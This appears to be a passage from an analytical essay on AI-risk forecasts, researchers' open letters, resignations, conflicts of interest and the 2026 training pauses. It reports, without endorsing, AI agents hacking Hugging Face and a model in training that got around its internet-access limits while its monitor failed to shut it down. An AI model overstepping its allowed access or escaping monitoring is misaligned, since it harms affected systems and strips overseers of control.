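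The question about disabling an AI system that seeks power shows that a correct forecast may do little to resolve the disagreement. The system had to have cost at least $10 million, and autonomous hacking counted as seeking power. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and they presumably cost far more than that to develop. If stopping them counts as trying to disable the system, which is debatable, the event has already happened. The concerned group had given it a 30 per cent chance and the sceptics 5 per cent, so a single "yes" would favour the concerned group's forecast by a factor of six.

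But according to the participants' own answers, after this event the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and the median concerned participant would put it at 30 per cent. The sceptics could admit they had been wrong about the hacking and still think extinction very unlikely. When the Institute scored the 2022 tournament, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

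Even waiting until 2100 might not show who was right. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12 per cent will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88 per cent, and the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent will have given it 80 per cent. The evidence would favour the sceptics by a factor of

0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25.

Someone who had considered the two estimates equally credible would then give the sceptics' estimate a 56 per cent chance of being the better one. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group's estimate by a factor of about 170, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

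Uncertainty about benchmarks also differs in kind from uncertainty about AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly like not knowing what is on the die. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about benchmarks because new results keep arriving, but they have no such results on how an AI far more capable than people would behave.

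The record on benchmarks is more relevant to claims about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, not far below the concerned group's 40 per cent. They were therefore less worried about this century largely because they expected change to be slow. If AI keeps advancing faster than forecasters expect, the sceptics will have less reason to assume that people have centuries to solve the problem, even if they are right that it can be solved.

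## How AI researchers have acted on their responsibility

Researchers' actions are often better evidence of the duties they accept than their survey answers, because some actions require giving up time, money or a job. Agreeing in a survey that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for them requires no such sacrifice. But someone can take a duty seriously and still act on a bad argument, so the technical reasons they gave also matter.

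### Naming possible harms in research papers

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering harms as well as benefits. Researchers doing purely theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. The conference told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of this section, although it could reject one on ethical grounds.

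Under the rule, scientists had to consider whom their work might hurt, which Heather Douglas thinks they must do anyway. Their expertise covered only part of this task. Someone who invents a way to recognise people by how they walk knows better than most whether it works on a person in a mask, but probably can't predict how the police would use it.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found that the statements varied in how specific and how certain they were. Other specialists can test a specific claim such as "cameras could identify masked protesters", but "any technology can be misused" is too general to test. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), which collected the whole conference's statements, concluded that organisers had to give authors better incentives and clearer guidance.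 Authors gained little by describing a serious harm and may have worried that it would put reviewers off.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. One question was whether authors had discussed negative effects on society, and they could answer "no" if they explained why. This made it easier for authors to avoid the subject, but the conference also expanded its ethics review, so reviewers were probably less likely to miss a serious ethical problem.

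Even filling in the checklist meant doing more than researchers usually had. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and a similar conference, published in 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. Only 15 per cent connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harms. All these papers came out before the 2020 rule, so the figures don't show how researchers write now.

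A conference can regulate only what people submit to it. Companies publish little about how they build their best models, and the closest thing to an impact statement for these models is the safety report the company releases at launch.

### Signing statements

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023 and regretted it within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, which deserve serious attention but not panic. Newspapers reported that experts feared extinction. Schneier admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and that he should learn "not to sign on to group statements".

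He had been a little careless, since the 22-word statement explicitly mentions extinction. But nobody reading the list of names could have known that one signatory rejected what most people took to be the statement's main claim. A signature shows only that someone accepted a text under some interpretation, and a very short text allows many interpretations.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn". They argued that as long as governments lack effective oversight of AI companies, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They were claiming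 a special responsibility based on first-hand knowledge that the public lacks.

The 13 signatories, six of whom withheld their names, mentioned extinction among the dangers without explaining how it would happen, but their requests did not depend on that danger. An employee who knows that her company has faked a safety test needs protection whether the likely result is a few frauds or a catastrophe.

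"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. In about 160 words, they wrote that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

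Seventy signatories added comments, which show how much they disagreed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied these comments from the letter's website. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Luke Bennett thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but wanted anyone who attempted it to plan it first.

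Some of the comments also gave better technical grounds than the letter. Dawn Song of Meta cited two tests in which AI agents had found and exploited real weaknesses in software. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters". A critic could try to refute this claim by producing such a test.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing signatories, though he would have liked it to be more explicit about existential risk. Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was harsher. He wrote that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, somebody would close it immediately. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaping agents or machines that replace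 humanity, and that readers would think of the first while many signatories had the second in mind. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and, in his view, correct.

It may well have been the right way to influence a government, but it was a worse way to inform the public, for the reason Schneier discovered. The same trade-off affected an earlier call for international "red lines" on AI. More than 200 people signed the call in September 2025, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that the call did not state what the red lines should be.

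The number of signatures is also hard to interpret. According to figures by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed "Pacing the Frontier", ranging from 9.8 per cent at Anthropic to 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Trask's staff totals came from LinkedIn and would include people who are not researchers, but the signatories also included non-researchers, such as a recruiter. A larger share of the senior scientists signed. Staff who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or not heard of the letter in time. At launch, 267 of the signatories were anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter's request.

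Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The letter mainly expressed a value judgement about surveillance and weapons, and it needed little technical support. Unlike "Pacing the Frontier", it asked the signatories' own employers to give something up.

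The Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which called Anthropic's behaviour reckless, on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 high-profile signatories, including the AI pioneer Judea Pearl. They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet [racing] to build it first", of undercutting its own safety pledges and of lobbying for rules that served its interests.

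Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that in February Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development if safety measures were inadequate. In its filing for the share offering, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next. Outsiders can check both of these points, but it is harder to establish that the company's lobbying was self-serving, since that depends on its motives.

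The statement's conclusion, that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", is less clear. Both supporters and opponents of faster AI development signed it, so they may not have meant the same thing by "safe". Two signatories have Nobel prizes, but in economics and physics. Oliver Hart's prize-winning work on contracts is relevant to how far a company's promises can be relied on, but Sheldon Glashow's work on particle physics is not.

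| Statement | Length | Signatories | Request or charge | Technical ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Hundreds of scientists, executives and others | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | None |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | One or two pages | 13 current and former employees | Let employees criticise their companies | Little, but the requests needed little |
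| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | About 160 words | 1,134 company employees at launch | Prepare ways to slow AI development | Automated research could outrun human control |
| MisAnthropic, November 2026 | A few sentences | At least 80 prominent people | Anthropic is reckless | Self-improving AI could escape control; most of the charges concern the company's conduct |

### Leaving

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI. He said the company had acted very responsibly, so his resignation was not a protest against it. He also gave *MIT Technology Review* a technical reason for changing his mind about AI: thousands of copies of a neural network can each learn something different and share it at once, while people have to teach one another slowly. Other specialists can check this claim, which is a reason to expect AI systems to know more than any person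 but doesn't imply that they will turn against people.

Jacob Coxon resigned in protest in September 2026, after three years of doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety (PBS, 2026). Six weeks before resigning, he had signed "Pacing the Frontier". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026).

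Coxon's accusation was about the companies' attitudes, which he was well placed to observe. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Coxon and Anthropic could both be right, because even the industry's strongest safeguards may be too weak.

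Evan Hubinger, who confirmed Coxon's account of what AI developers believe, stayed at Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he considered today's models low risk but worried about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to make such systems behave as intended. He and Coxon apparently agreed about much of the danger but drew opposite conclusions about where to work.

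David Robinson, the former head of OpenAI's safety reports, gave more specific reasons when he resigned in October. Besides comparing AI with other dangerous industries, he described an incident in which a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have switched the model off automatically but only alerted staff (Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*). He also said that Anthropic had once disabled some of its own safeguards by mistake. Engineers with access to the records can check these claims, but his wider conclusion that overconfidence in Silicon Valley causes such failures is harder to test.

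Robinson called resigning from OpenAI "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. Alex Turner, who had criticised both sides of the 2019 debate about instrumental convergence, left Google DeepMind in June. He later warned on Australian television that AI systems might use biological laboratories to make a pathogen if people gave them broad powers, Sky News Arabia reported.

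Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Resignations also draw attention to one side of the debate, since researchers who are satisfied with their company's safeguards have no reason to announce that they are staying.

### Staying

Some researchers have spoken out without resigning. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published video testimonies from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said the companies were racing one another "kind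 of blindfolded". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both companies and is now at a nonprofit, said it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct" with the public.

The usual argument for staying at an AI company is that the people who build safeguards need access to the systems. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that safety teams have to "sprint" to prevent new risks every few months. If everyone who shared his worry resigned, the work would fall to people who worried less. Insiders can also argue against a bad decision before anyone outside knows about it. Paul Christiano, who now thinks an irreversible loss of control could come very soon, recently joined OpenAI's board, where he can presumably do more to prevent it than he could as a critic.

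The opposing argument is that respected safety researchers who join an AI company lend credibility to the work they fear, and that their names may help the company more than anything else they do there. According to Mint, the MisAnthropic Statement accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. In an article on the AI Now Institute's website, Heidy Khlaaf called this reputation a "veneer of safety" and said the company had always paid too little attention to the harm its chatbots can do now.

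Suppose that, without a certain scientist, a company's next model would carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster. Her work removes one twentieth of any risk, so it would reduce this to 9.5 per cent. But suppose her reputation also helps the company to raise money and build a more powerful model, which would carry an 11 per cent risk without her safeguards. With them, the risk is

0.95 × 11 = 10.45 per cent,

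and the world would have been slightly safer if she had never joined. She breaks even if her reputation raises the risk from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. She can see the effect of her work every day, but she can hardly observe the effect of her reputation, so she may easily overestimate the good she does.

An insider's influence can also shrink. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Palisade that before she left in 2024, the company was becoming more siloed and the technology's direction was getting harder to shape. The case for staying weakens as a researcher loses the ability to change decisions and publish unwelcome results, however worried they are.

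### Who gains from warnings and reassurance

Equity gives researchers at AI companies a large financial interest in reassuring people. Anthropic's share offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so an employee's 0.001 per cent stake would be worth $15 million. Such an employee could still be honest, but might find it easy to believe that the company is careful enough. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, Coxon has pledged to donate his equity.

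Companies have also used equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed the "right to warn" letter, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. A few weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it was removing them.

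While such agreements were in force, the public could not learn much from a former employee's silence. Confidentiality rules still cause a milder version of this problem. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Companies have legitimate secrets, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a rule has protected a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

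People who warn about AI's dangers have interests too. Coxon's resignation made him famous. Palisade Research and the Center for AI Safety rely on donors who take the dangers seriously. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, gave thanks that people trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. His influence might decline if he concluded that the danger was small, though this is not evidence that he profits from his warnings. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the MisAnthropic Statement, co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

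Companies may also gain by warning about their own products. Researchers who spoke to Palisade insisted that their fears were sincere, which suggests that they had often been accused of marketing. Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that sells shares must disclose serious risks or risk being sued, so this warning may reflect legal caution as much as scientific concern.

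Nearly everyone who knows much about AI has one of these interests, and having one does not show that a person is wrong. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, and Hubinger made two. He said that today's models were low risk, despite being a safety researcher, and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to control future AI, despite working there and speaking shortly before its share offering.

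### The pauses of 2026

Companies and governments decided on the year's most costly precautions. Sam Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). In September OpenAI also held back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks, but Nolan reports that it did so to comply with US export controls.

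Researchers may have argued for these pauses inside their companies, but no association of AI researchers called them or could have extended them to competitors. The biologists did both with their own pause in 1974. "Pacing the Frontier" says that competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate this problem and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". OpenAI's pause partly supports him, since the company stopped for a while without waiting for its rivals and still launched a new flagship model in September.
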